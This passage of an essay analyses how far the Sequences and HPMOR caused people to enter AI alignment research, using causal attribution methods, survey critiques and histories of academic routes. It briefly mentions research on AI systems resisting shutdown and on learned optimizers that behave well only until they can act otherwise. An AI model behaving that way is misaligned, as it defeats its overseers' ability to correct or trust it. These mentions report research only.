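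But the Shapley value gives the book ½ of the credit both when either influence was enough and when both were necessary. A funder most needs to know which case applies, because removing the book would lose a researcher only if both were necessary. Suppose a charity can give books either to three future researchers whom EA groups would have persuaded anyway or to one who has no other route into the field. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 1, so a charity that went by them would choose the three and add no one to the field.

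Pre-emption causes trouble here too, because the formula doesn't account for what actually happened first. The EA group that would have come along a year later gets half the credit for a woman it never met. In another of Sempere's examples, three qualified people apply for one job worth 100 units. The employer gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two who weren't hired.

The shares also depend on how you list the influences, as Sempere admits. Neel Nanda's history could be divided into four necessary steps: HPMOR, the summer camp, his EA friends and the call with 80,000 Hours. The novel would then get a quarter of the credit. If you count the friends and the call together as "effective altruism", it gets a third. With ten influences, there are 1,024 combinations to judge, almost none of which anyone has observed. Calculating a Shapley value takes more counterfactuals than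 asking what Nanda would have done without the novel, so it doesn't help anyone who can't answer that question.

Greenland and Robins treat the division as a separate question. In a compensation case, they say, how much each party should pay for a joint harm is a legal matter, and the payments need not be equal even when two causes were equally necessary. A similar distinction seems right for books. Shapley values may be a fair way to divide credit, but the probability of necessity and the years gained are better guides to who entered because of the writings.

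### One reader's life, or history

The *individual-level counterfactual* used so far removes a text from one person's life. The novel still exists, LessWrong is still busy, and the EA group at her university still has a table at the freshers' fair. The *field-level counterfactual* removes the text from history, along with everything that depended on it.

The same person can get different answers at the two levels. Go back to the reader of 2010, who had a 92% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 without the Sequences. Suppose that half of her other chances existed only because other people had read them: the friend who would have told her about alignment, say, or the workshop she would have attended. Without the essays anywhere, her yearly chances fall to 2.5%, 7.5% and 15%, and her chance of arriving by the end of 2025 falls to 69%. The probability that she needed the essays rises from 8%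 to 31%. (How much of the EA route really depended on Yudkowsky is a historical question, with evidence of its own.)

Yudkowsky's writing can also lead people who never read it to become alignment researchers, through its effect on the field. Marius Hobbhahn's path into the field began with a copy of *Superintelligence*. If Bostrom's book would have had fewer readers without LessWrong, Hobbhahn's entry might have depended on the Sequences existing, even if he didn't need to read them.

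Taking away one reader's copy of HPMOR could also have affected her more than if the book had never been written. In 2012, there might have been nothing else to draw her into the field, so without her copy she would never have entered. But if Yudkowsky had never written HPMOR, another author might have seen the gap and written something that did the same for her, much as Leibniz would have given us calculus without Newton. Perhaps no one wrote that other book because HPMOR already existed.

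Whether somebody else would have done her work also depends on the level. If MIRI hired her in 2013 over an equally good runner-up, removing the Sequences from her life alone would give the runner-up the job, and the research would hardly change. But a runner-up for a job at MIRI in 2013 probably came through the Sequences too, so removing them from history would remove both candidates.

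## How does self-selection inflate the credit?

To estimate how many readers entered alignment research because of the Sequences, we have to compare readers with similar people who never read them, and such people are hard to find. A teenager who enjoys mathematics, wonders about AI and worries about large moral questions is more likely than her classmates to read the essays. She is also more likely to become an alignment researcher, even if she never reads them. So when readers enter the field more often than non-readers, part of the difference comes from what the readers were like beforehand, which statisticians call confounding.

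Turner, Kumar and Saunders, for example, were already in computing when they found Yudkowsky's work. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents said they had come across two sets of ideas separately, often rationality and EA, and only later learned that they were connected. No question covered this, so the real number is probably much higher. People with these interests seem to find the same ideas through several routes.

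### A worked example

Imagine 1,000,000 able students, of whom 100,000 are already keen on mathematics, AI and large moral questions. A fifth of the keen students read the Sequences, compared with 1% of the others. Without reading, 0.5% of the keen students and 0.01% of the others would become alignment researchers, and reading doubles the chance in both groups. (None of these figures comes from data.)

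| Group | Students | Enter the field | Would enter without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen readers | 20,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Other readers | 9,000 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Keen non-readers | 80,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Other non-readers | 891,000 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 690.9 | 590 |

About 202 readers enter the field. Reading the essays doubled their chances, so about 101 of them would have entered anyway and the other 101 would not have entered without the essays. The probability of necessity is therefore 50%.

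Now suppose we can see who read the essays and who entered, but not who was keen. Of the 29,000 readers, 0.70% entered, compared with 0.05% of non-readers. At the non-readers' rate, about 15 readers would have entered, so we credit the essays with the other 187, or 93% of the readers who entered. This overstates the essays' effect because 69% of readers were keen to begin with, compared with 8% of non-readers.

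If the essays had no effect, 101 readers would still have entered, and the same method would attribute 86 of them to the essays. A naive comparison therefore gives 93% for essays that double a reader's chances and about 86% for essays that do nothing. A figure that high in real data would be very weak evidence that the writings work.

We could fix this by comparing keen readers only with keen non-readers. Their rates are 1% and 0.5%, which gives the right answer. But nobody recorded how keen these people were at 14, so a researcher would have to use a stand-in, such as a mathematics degree. Suppose 60% of keen students and 20% of the others take one, whatever they have read. Comparing readers with non-readers separately among mathematics graduates and among everyone else then lowers the estimate only from 93% to 90%. Most of the bias remains because a mathematics degree is a poor guide to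 who was keen.

### Correcting for prior interest

In 2000, Jin Tian and Pearl worked out how to correct the naive figure, on the assumption that reading never deters anyone who would otherwise have entered:

$$PN=\underbrace{\frac{P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')}{P(y\mid x)}}_{\text{naive figure}}+\underbrace{\frac{P(y\mid x')-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}}_{\text{correction}}$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the share of readers who enter, $P(y\mid x')$ is the share of non-readers who enter, and $P(x,y)$ is the share of all students who both read and enter. The crucial term is $P(y_{x'})$, the share of all students who would enter if none of them read the essays. In the example this is 590 in a million, or 0.059%. With every rate as a percentage, the formula gives

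$$PN=\frac{0.69586-0.05037}{0.69586}+\frac{0.05037-0.05900}{0.02018}\approx 92.8\%-42.8\%=50\%$$

The naive calculation assumes that, without the essays, everyone would have entered the field at the non-readers' rate of 0.05037%. That rate is too low by fewer than nine people in 100,000, but the error adds 43 percentage points to the answer because so few students both read the essays and enter the field.

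The correction for self-selection depends only on how often readers would have become alignment researchers without the essays. Some people may pick up HPMOR because they are easier than most to win over with a novel. This self-selection does not inflate the credit, since the novel did win them over.

Nobody knows the value of $P(y_{x'})$. If we know only who read and who entered, and still assume that reading never deters anyone, then between 489 and 691 of the million students would have entered without the essays. The lower figure counts only the non-readers who entered, which would mean that all 202 readers who entered needed the essays. The higher figure includes those readers too, which would mean that none of them did. The probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Tian and Pearl prove that this is true in general, so surveying more people wouldn't narrow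 the range.

We can do better if we're willing to guess how much more inclined towards the field readers were. Let $k$ be the number of times likelier than non-readers they would have been to enter without the essays. Readers in the example actually entered at 13.8 times the non-readers' rate, so

$$PN=1-\frac{k}{13.8}$$

If readers were no more inclined than non-readers ($k=1$), this gives the naive 93%, which is the maximum unless readers were less inclined. With $k=3$ it gives 78%, and with $k=10$ it gives 28%. The true value of $k$ in the example is 6.9. Somebody who is sure that readers were at most three times as inclined can be sure that at least 78% of them needed the essays, but it's hard to see what would justify being that sure.

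The assumption that reading never deters anyone is also doubtful. Respondents in the 2020 survey reported negative feelings and negative effects more often for items linked to rationalism than for the others. As Rose points out, the survey would have missed anyone the ideas had driven away completely. Deterrence raises the share of entrants who needed the essays. If the essays put off 20 of the 101 readers who would have entered without them, then 81 of the 202 who did enter would have done so anyway, and the other 121 (60%) needed the essays.

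*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives a more extreme example. An exposure raises the chance of an outcome from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in another. If the groups are the same size, the overall chance drops from 45% to 25%, so the exposure prevents more cases than it causes. Yet at least 60% of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without it. By the same logic, a book could shrink a field overall and still be the reason most of its fans in the field are there.

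An experiment that gave a book to random students would help. If recipients were at least twice as likely as other students to enter the field, then at least half of the recipients who entered wouldn't have done so without the book. But recipients in a trial aren't the same people as those who seek a book out. In an example from Tian and Pearl, 16 in 1,000 patients who receive a drug in a trial die, compared with 14 in 1,000 who don't. The drug seems to have caused an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, only 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Together, the two sets of data imply that terminally ill patients avoid the drug, and that it caused every death among those who chose it. Similarly, giving HPMOR to random students would measure its effect on students in general, and we would need further data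 to learn its effect on those who found it for themselves.

### Asking the readers

Surveys like Open Philanthropy's rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them rather than comparing readers with non-readers. In principle, this could avoid the self-selection problem, because people know things about their past that no data set records. Nanda, for example, knows how curious he was before he read HPMOR.

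In its 2020 form, Open Philanthropy told respondents to compare themselves with people of similar abilities and background, "but not necessarily altruistic inclinations and interests", which encouraged them to ignore the most important difference. In the worked example, a keen reader has a 1% chance of entering the field, twice that of a keen non-reader and about 20 times that of the average non-reader. A reader who follows the form's instructions has to explain the twentyfold difference and could easily credit a favourite book, though some respondents credited their own temperament instead. Open Philanthropy told respondents that the comparison would be crude and wouldn't account for qualities that led them to seek out different things. It also asked whether some other event would have had a similar effect, but it didn't use the answers in its measures of credit.

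Mueller, Gaus and Rech proposed in 2014 that evaluators ask people what they would have been like without an influence. Mueller and Gaus (2018) tested the idea in 40 small online trials, reported in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*. Participants watched a seven-minute video about organ donation, rated their attitudes or knowledge, and then estimated what their ratings would have been had they not watched it. On average, their estimates of the video's effect were 0.12 standard deviations below the effect measured by randomised comparison, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.08. In the trials about attitudes, the video's effect was 0.32 standard deviations and the average error was 0.04.

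That is impressive, and there's no sign that people exaggerated. But these participants may have remembered what they thought a few minutes earlier. The same researchers had previously found that a two-week delay made little difference, and they knew of no tests with longer delays. They had also found that people judged effects on their attitudes more accurately than effects on their behaviour, which has many more causes. Choosing a career is behaviour, and a researcher who read HPMOR at 14 may be judging its effect ten years later. Mueller and Gaus add that people sometimes exaggerate a benefit to justify the effort they put in. Watching a short video takes almost no effort, but reading HPMOR takes a lot.

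Studies of employment programmes are closer to the question of careers, and in them participants are much worse at judging whether they were helped. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) used three randomised experiments in the United States to estimate how much a programme had helped different kinds of participant, then compared those estimates with whether participants said it had helped them. They found essentially no relationship in two of the experiments. In the third, people who had probably benefited more were modestly more likely to say the programme had helped.

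*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2012), an earlier presentation by the same economists, describes the largest failure in detail. The Job Training Partnership Act paid for training in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and a survey asked participants whether it had helped them to get a job or do it better. Among young men, 67% said yes, although those in the programme earned, if anything, less over the next 18 months than those the experiment had kept out. Participants with better jobs and higher earnings were more likely to credit the training. They seem to have reasoned that if things had gone well, the programme must have helped.

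The same habit would be a bigger problem in Open Philanthropy's survey. Open Philanthropy chose people whose careers looked promising, so nearly all of them had a good outcome to explain. A researcher who remembers HPMOR fondly and now has an interesting job at DeepMind might credit the novel for the same reason that the trainees credited their training.

The experiment where participants did better tested a Connecticut welfare reform that put a time limit on benefits. Its survey asked whether the limit had made them go to work sooner than they otherwise would have. The economists suspect that the precise wording helped. They suggest going further by asking participants to imagine 100 similar people for whom the programme was unexpectedly unavailable, and to say how many would have a job today. A survey on alignment could ask how many of 100 people who had the respondent's abilities and interests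 at 14, but never came across HPMOR, would be working on alignment now. Respondents would still have to guess, but they would at least be comparing themselves with people who had the same interests.

Even then, they would have to remember their earlier interests correctly. Smith and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Conway and Ross put randomly chosen students through a study-skills course. The students ended up no better at studying than the control group, but they reported that they had improved, and they remembered starting out worse than they had said at the time. An alignment researcher may similarly remember her younger self as less curious, or less troubled by the state of the world, than she was. She may also give a novel credit that belongs to two years of lectures and conversations, because the novel is easier to remember.

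### Who gets asked

A survey of people who entered the field can't show how many of them would have entered anyway. In the worked example, 202 of the 691 new researchers have read the essays. If all 202 credit the essays, 29% of the researchers surveyed would name them as an influence, although only 15% needed them. The survey would leave out the other 28,798 readers, who went into other work.

How surveyors find people can raise the 29% further. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers for names, including some who worked on building the EA and rationality communities and some who belonged to organisations that respondents would rate. It wanted people who knew enough about EA and related ideas, or knew the senders well enough, not to find the questions weird. A machine-learning researcher who had moved into alignment without meeting either community was less likely to be chosen. If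 a funder invites 60% of the readers in the example but only 30% of the other new researchers, readers make up 45% of the invitations. The field would then look much more dependent on the essays than it is, even though the chance that any one reader needed them would be the same.

So few people declined that refusals can't have distorted the results much. But Open Philanthropy thought people on the fringes of its social network were somewhat less likely to answer, which would bias the results in the same direction as the choice of whom to invite.

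### Prompts and sorting

In Open Philanthropy's survey, the credit an influence received depended on how the question was asked. When respondents chose from a list of 34 influences, Open Philanthropy came first or second. On the measures based on open questions, it came 13th or 15th. Open Philanthropy says that people should mostly ignore its rank, because respondents knew it would see their names and may have credited it for other groups' work that it had funded. But the ranks of other influences also changed with the type of question. Local and student EA groups came first, or tied for first, on the open questions, but fourth or seventh when respondents had the list.

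About 20% of the 50 respondents Open Philanthropy examined closely also gave inconsistent answers. They first named an organisation, written work or discussion platform among the most important influences on their lives, but after seeing the list, they ranked one they hadn't named above it. Some may have switched from judging how much something helped them to judging how much they liked it, while the list may have reminded others of something they had forgotten. Open Philanthropy couldn't say which answers were more accurate.

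Prompting probably doesn't explain much of Yudkowsky's credit. He was well ahead of the other authors in 2023, when respondents weren't given a list, though they still knew who was asking.

The way answers were sorted favoured books more clearly, since a friend's casual tip to read HPMOR counted as coming in through HPMOR. Open Philanthropy filed only about 26% of first contacts under personal contact, although another 10% or so had also involved another person in some way. The credit for those roughly 22 people went elsewhere, often to whatever the other person had recommended, such as the Sequences or Peter Singer's thought experiment about a drowning child. Someone whose friends recommended HPMOR might well have heard about alignment from them the following year even without reading it.

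### Credit that goes missing

Other errors make the writings look less important than they were. Someone who read the Sequences may explain alignment to a friend, who then enters the field without reading Yudkowsky and credits the conversation. In 2020, no more than two respondents named the same person as the one who had introduced them to these ideas, so many different people must have made the introductions. Nobody seems to have asked how many of those people had learned the ideas from Yudkowsky.

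Self-selection inflates this indirect credit too. If each of the 202 readers who enter in the worked example had a one-in-five chance of bringing in a friend who hadn't read the essays, they would add about 40 researchers. Only about 20 of those friends would depend on the essays, because half of the 202 readers would have entered anyway and could still have persuaded their friends. The essays' total effect would be about 121 researchers, which is more than the 101 in the original example but only half of the 242 who either read the essays or were brought in by a reader.

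Readers can also forget where they got an idea. A student who read "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" at 15 might find it obvious at 22 that a machine could carry out an instruction in a disastrous way. She might then credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with her decision to work on the problem, forgetting that the earlier essay had made the paper's argument seem natural.

Embarrassment could also hide some of the novel's influence, if Scott Alexander is right about the MIT students who admit to it only in private, but the evidence for this is thin. Open Philanthropy's respondents had more negative feelings, on average, about rationalist organisations and writings than about the rest of its list, and people who dislike a community may be slow to credit its founder. Respondents also knew that their answers weren't anonymous, although they could use a separate form for anything they preferred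 not to sign. But Open Philanthropy had put Yudkowsky's writing on the list itself, so they had less reason to hide the influence of a Harry Potter novel than an MIT student talking in front of other people.

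## Would these readers have arrived through machine learning or academia?

Many readers of the Sequences and HPMOR, like Turner, Kumar and Saunders, would have worked with computers anyway. Most people who enter alignment research through training programmes have a similar background. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) describes the median MATS participant as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Kidd thinks most participants would have gone into AI without the programme.

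Kidd was answering critics who feared that MATS drew people into AI who would then make it more powerful, so he had a reason to stress this. His claim also only partly answers the question, because most people who work in AI don't work on making it safe. He adds that participants generally came from the AI safety and EA communities, and that MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places like LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours job board. The participants' degrees had prepared them for alignment research, but they seem to have heard about it elsewhere.

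### Alignment work that began as machine learning

Some alignment research would probably exist even if Yudkowsky had never written anything, because machine-learning researchers started it for their own reasons.

In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which described a method for training a system on human judgements. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot learned to do whatever the network scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down what a backflip was. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

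Three early ideas about how machines could learn what people want seem to have come from outside the rationalist community. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in 1998 that a machine could work out what someone wants by watching what they do. By 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were training programs with a person's approval and disapproval. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University published a method for learning from comparisons between pairs of short behaviours.

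"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) came partly from the rationalist community, since at least three of its six authors had some tie to it. Paul Christiano had written for LessWrong and worked on mathematics with MIRI, Jan Leike had written a paper with two MIRI researchers, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011. Without these three, somebody would probably still have combined the older ideas about learning from human feedback with deep neural networks within a few years, because the result is useful to anyone whose goal is hard to put into code. But they might have presented it as an easier way to program robots, and a student who read it might not have noticed a safety problem.

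Research on adversarial robustness began with less connection to LessWrong. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, showed that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They wanted to understand what such networks learn, and their paper has no visible connection to rationalism. Interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside neural networks and is now Neel Nanda's field, also has academic precursors. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues in Montreal described how to find the image that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network.

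A reader who missed Yudkowsky could easily have joined one of these lines of work. Whether that would have made her an alignment researcher depends on whether we define the field by topic or by purpose. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used software to sort thousands of papers and forum posts into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. In the cluster they labelled "agent alignment", the most prolific authors were Sergey Levine, with 55 articles, and Pieter Abbeel, with 34. Both are Berkeley professors best known for their work on robot learning. If a thesis on that topic in Levine's group counts as alignment research, a good many readers would have arrived anyway, but far fewer would have if we count only people who set out to stop advanced AI from going wrong. People who credit a book with bringing them into the field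 usually seem to have this narrower definition in mind.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio show that people can come to worry about advanced AI from inside the profession.

Russell has worried the longest. In 1995, when Yudkowsky was a teenager, Russell and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of what became the standard AI textbook with a section called "What if we do succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the concern back to Alan Turing and to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Russell knew Yudkowsky's work before he made safety his main subject, since the 2009 edition of the textbook refers readers to Yudkowsky's paper on how to build a friendly AI, but it is hard to say whether that work influenced him.

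Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern neural networks, changed his mind much later. In a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton tells Bostrom at a conference that he doesn't expect human-level AI before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought such systems were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. He cited the progress of large language models.

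Bengio once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that it might be only years or decades off. He says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out, and began to think about the future his children and grandchild would have.

Hinton had discussed the dangers of AI with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, but he only became alarmed eight years later, after seeing a new generation of AI systems. He and Bengio did eventually come to the problem through their work in machine learning, without much help from rationalist writing, but a reader in 2010 who needed the same evidence would have waited 13 years for it. We also hear about these two men because they changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, watched the same systems improve and still thinks the fears are overblown.

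### What 97 researchers made of the argument

Ordinary machine-learning researchers are a better guide than three famous ones. In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The invitations didn't mention AI safety, which should have made them less likely to attract people who already cared about it. But few invitees replied, and those who did may have been friendlier than average.

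In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report that 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. At the time of the interviews, LessWrong had existed for 13 years, and the 2017 paper on human preferences had been out for nearly five. More than half of these researchers had apparently pursued careers in machine learning without coming across the term "AI alignment".

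Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers disagreed about both. Some expected people to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. Others thought testing would catch it, or that designers wouldn't choose an objective that caused it.

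Of the 55 interviewees who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. But Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never happen. If none of the 42 interviewees who did not answer would have been interested, the share among all 97 would be 13%. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive.

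Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates (2022) notes in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that, strangely, none of the people who did something new had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Stated interest may therefore be a poor guide to what people do. Gates suspects that many researchers thought they were being asked whether they had room for an alignment project close to their existing work. Few were considering a complete change of direction like Turner's.

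Three of the 97 were already working on alignment, and all three were academics. If 3% were typical, there would have been thousands of alignment researchers in 2022, when the usual estimates were in the low hundreds. With only three people, the difference could easily be chance, or they may have defined alignment work more broadly than the people who make the estimates.

These interviews probably understate how open a typical reader of HPMOR would have been, because readers tend to be younger than the people interviewed. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* looks at a larger survey from the summer of 2022, in which machine-learning researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried about advanced AI than more experienced ones. Marius Hobbhahn had the same impression after talking to more than 100 academics, though Gates found no clear difference by age.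 In the larger survey, people who had thought more about human-level AI were also more worried. Thinking about it may make people worry, or worried people may just spend more time thinking about it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, even after two years of publicity about ChatGPT.

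### A student in 2010 and a student in 2024

A computer science student in 2010 who had never read Yudkowsky had few academic routes into alignment. The two main organisations working on it were MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and neither was in a computer science department. The first large round of grants for academics came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy to 37 research teams. A year later, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Before then, a student who wanted to write a thesis on alignment would usually have had to persuade a supervisor to allow it.

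Supervisors were hard to persuade for some time afterwards. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what you feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

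The field was tiny in 2015, though estimates of its size are rough. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed the organisations doing technical safety work and guessed how many full-time researchers each had. His model gave about 50 for 2015. A commenter who had been around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high, because the model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded.

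Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated the number at about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022. McAleese estimated about 300 for 2022. Todd later raised his estimate to 300, explaining that the earlier one was off the top of his head and had missed a year's growth. By 2025 McAleese counted about 600 people in technical work and another 500 in areas such as policy. His count may be low, since he has revised his figures for past years upwards as he found more organisations.

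Todd also thought that more than 100,000 people were working to make AI more capable. Using McAleese's figure of 300, there was about one technical safety researcher for every 330 people in the rest of AI. If someone with the temperament of an HPMOR fan was 20 times as likely as other people in AI to be working on safety in 2022, her chance would still have been only about 6%. This estimate is too low in that it leaves out people who would have moved into safety later, but too high in that the 300 include people who came because of the writings. For someone who read the Sequences in 2010, a career in machine learning was very unlikely to lead to alignment work within ten years.

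By 2024, a student who had never read Yudkowsky had probably heard Hinton's warnings on the news, and could have found safety papers in the programme of a big conference. Saphra told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that academia was "not hurting for students". Asked on the EA Forum what had happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety" figure, McAleese said he suspected that the field had grown faster in universities than in new EA organisations. This is a guess, but he has spent more time counting people in the field than almost anyone.

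Recent entrants still often describe discovering the field outside university. *An outsider's roadmap into AI safety research 2025* (2025) is a guide by someone who found the subject through 80,000 Hours and Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits some of the field's growth to large language models, but argues that the field would have been much smaller without deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours does that kind of recruitment, so this is partly a judgement on its own work. Even if the argument is right, a student in 2024 had plenty of ways to hear about alignment without reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

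By then, getting in was the harder part. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an analysis of applications to MATS, gives 1,184 completed ones for the summer 2024 cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026, when the programme made about 120 offers. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Employers relied heavily on references from people they trusted, and used fellowships like MATS to watch candidates work before hiring them.

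This changes what a reader adds to the field. A student who applies because of HPMOR and gets one of those 120 places probably displaces someone nearly as good, so the field ends up about the same size. In 2010 there was often no other candidate, so a reader who joined was more likely to make the field larger.

Reading may still have helped applicants. In 2023 MATS expected them to know as much about alignment as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and to engage seriously with difficult questions about AI safety. A machine-learning student new to the subject would have been behind a LessWrong regular, but could have caught up much faster by taking a course than by spending years on a forum.

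### What universities would have left out

Whether academia could have replaced rationalist writing also depends on the kind of research. Kirchner and colleagues found that applied work appeared mostly as academic-style papers, while theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum. The largest of their five clusters, with 988 articles, was "alignment foundations", which tries to clarify basic concepts and is where the field began. Its most prolific authors were Stuart Armstrong, with 154 articles, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, with 95 and 94. Garrabrant and Demski worked at MIRI. These totals show who was doing the theoretical work, but they exaggerate how much of the field's effort went into it, because a short forum post counts as much as a long paper.

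Much of this work belongs to what MIRI called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. One problem it studies is that an AI is part of the world it reasons about. The AI can't hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include the AI and therefore the model itself. Standard theories of rational choice mostly avoid this problem by treating the reasoner as if it were outside the world. Machine-learning departments had little reason to work on it, since a solution wouldn't make any existing system work better.

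Academics did reach some parts of it on their own. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs that can read each other's code can safely cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally do better by betraying the other, if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Ten years later Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others published a version in which the programs could differ, as long as each could prove that the other would cooperate. Logicians and game theorists might have found this version without them. It's harder to believe that they would have seen it as part of a larger problem about AI, or that anyone would have paid a dozen people to work on that problem full time.

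Armstrong is harder to classify, because he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford but also sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences. The institute's existence is therefore weak evidence of what academia would have done by itself.

Universities already had reward learning and would mostly have neglected agent foundations, but some research falls between the two and would probably have come late. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, who was working with MIRI, and four co-authors published "Risks from Learned Optimization". They argued that training could produce a system that has a goal of its own and behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. The laboratories now test language models for this. Academic researchers might have started such tests once a model had visibly deceived somebody, but in 2019 no model was capable enough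 to show the problem.

The readers most likely to have arrived through machine learning anyway are therefore those who do applied work and started after about 2017. Saunders could plausibly have encountered the subject while at Google. Turner is harder to place. He finished his doctorate at Oregon State under Tadepalli, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on learning from comparisons, so a suitable supervisor was already at his university, but he went looking for one because of what he had read. Kumar had the least chance of arriving through academia. When he found the Sequences, hardly any computer science departments were studying the kind of question MIRI wanted to apply his mathematics to, and he would probably otherwise have gone on proving things about software.

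## Would they have arrived through effective altruism, and did that route need the writings?

Readers who would never have heard about alignment in a computer science department might still have heard about it from effective altruists. Some of them found EA independently of LessWrong. In the 2020 survey, 13 people (6%) had met two sets of ideas separately, and some of these people had discovered both LessWrong and GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Open Philanthropy counted these stories after noticing them while sorting the answers, and thinks the true share is higher.

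These 13 people are the best evidence that some readers had another way into the field. We know EA could reach a reader who found GiveWell by herself, whereas for others we usually have to guess from their degree or temperament whether it would have appealed to them. We still can't tell how many readers would have found EA by themselves, because someone who joined LessWrong in 2012 would soon have met effective altruists there. Finding EA also might not have led her to alignment, since in 2012 GiveWell would have recommended the best charities for preventing malaria.

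Several routes into EA had no obvious link to Yudkowsky. Four respondents found the 80,000 Hours website by googling careers that do good, and two came through Peter Singer's class at Princeton. The blog Wait But Why introduced about half as many people to EA as Giving What We Can did. Some had read its post on careers, and others one on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The median respondent first met any of these ideas at 20, and only 27% did so at 18 or younger. So a reader who picked up HPMOR at 14, as Nanda did, might otherwise not have heard about EA until university.

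### Researchers who came through EA

Rohin Shah seems to have entered this way. He was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) Shah says in his EA Forum profile that he used to run the EA groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington. He began his doctorate on program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs. According to Machine Ethics' *AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, he then became convinced that it was really important to build safe, aligned AI, and moved to Russell's centre at Berkeley at the start of his fourth year, probably in 2017. These short biographies don't credit any particular book or essay.

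Yudkowsky's ideas may still have reached Shah. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he says he started out unaware of several ideas he now finds important, because they were missing from the AI safety literature that effective altruists commonly read. At first he thought the goal was to work out people's "utility function", a score for every possible future, and have an AI maximise it. He later gave this up, and says his views changed so much "because I was just so wrong initially".

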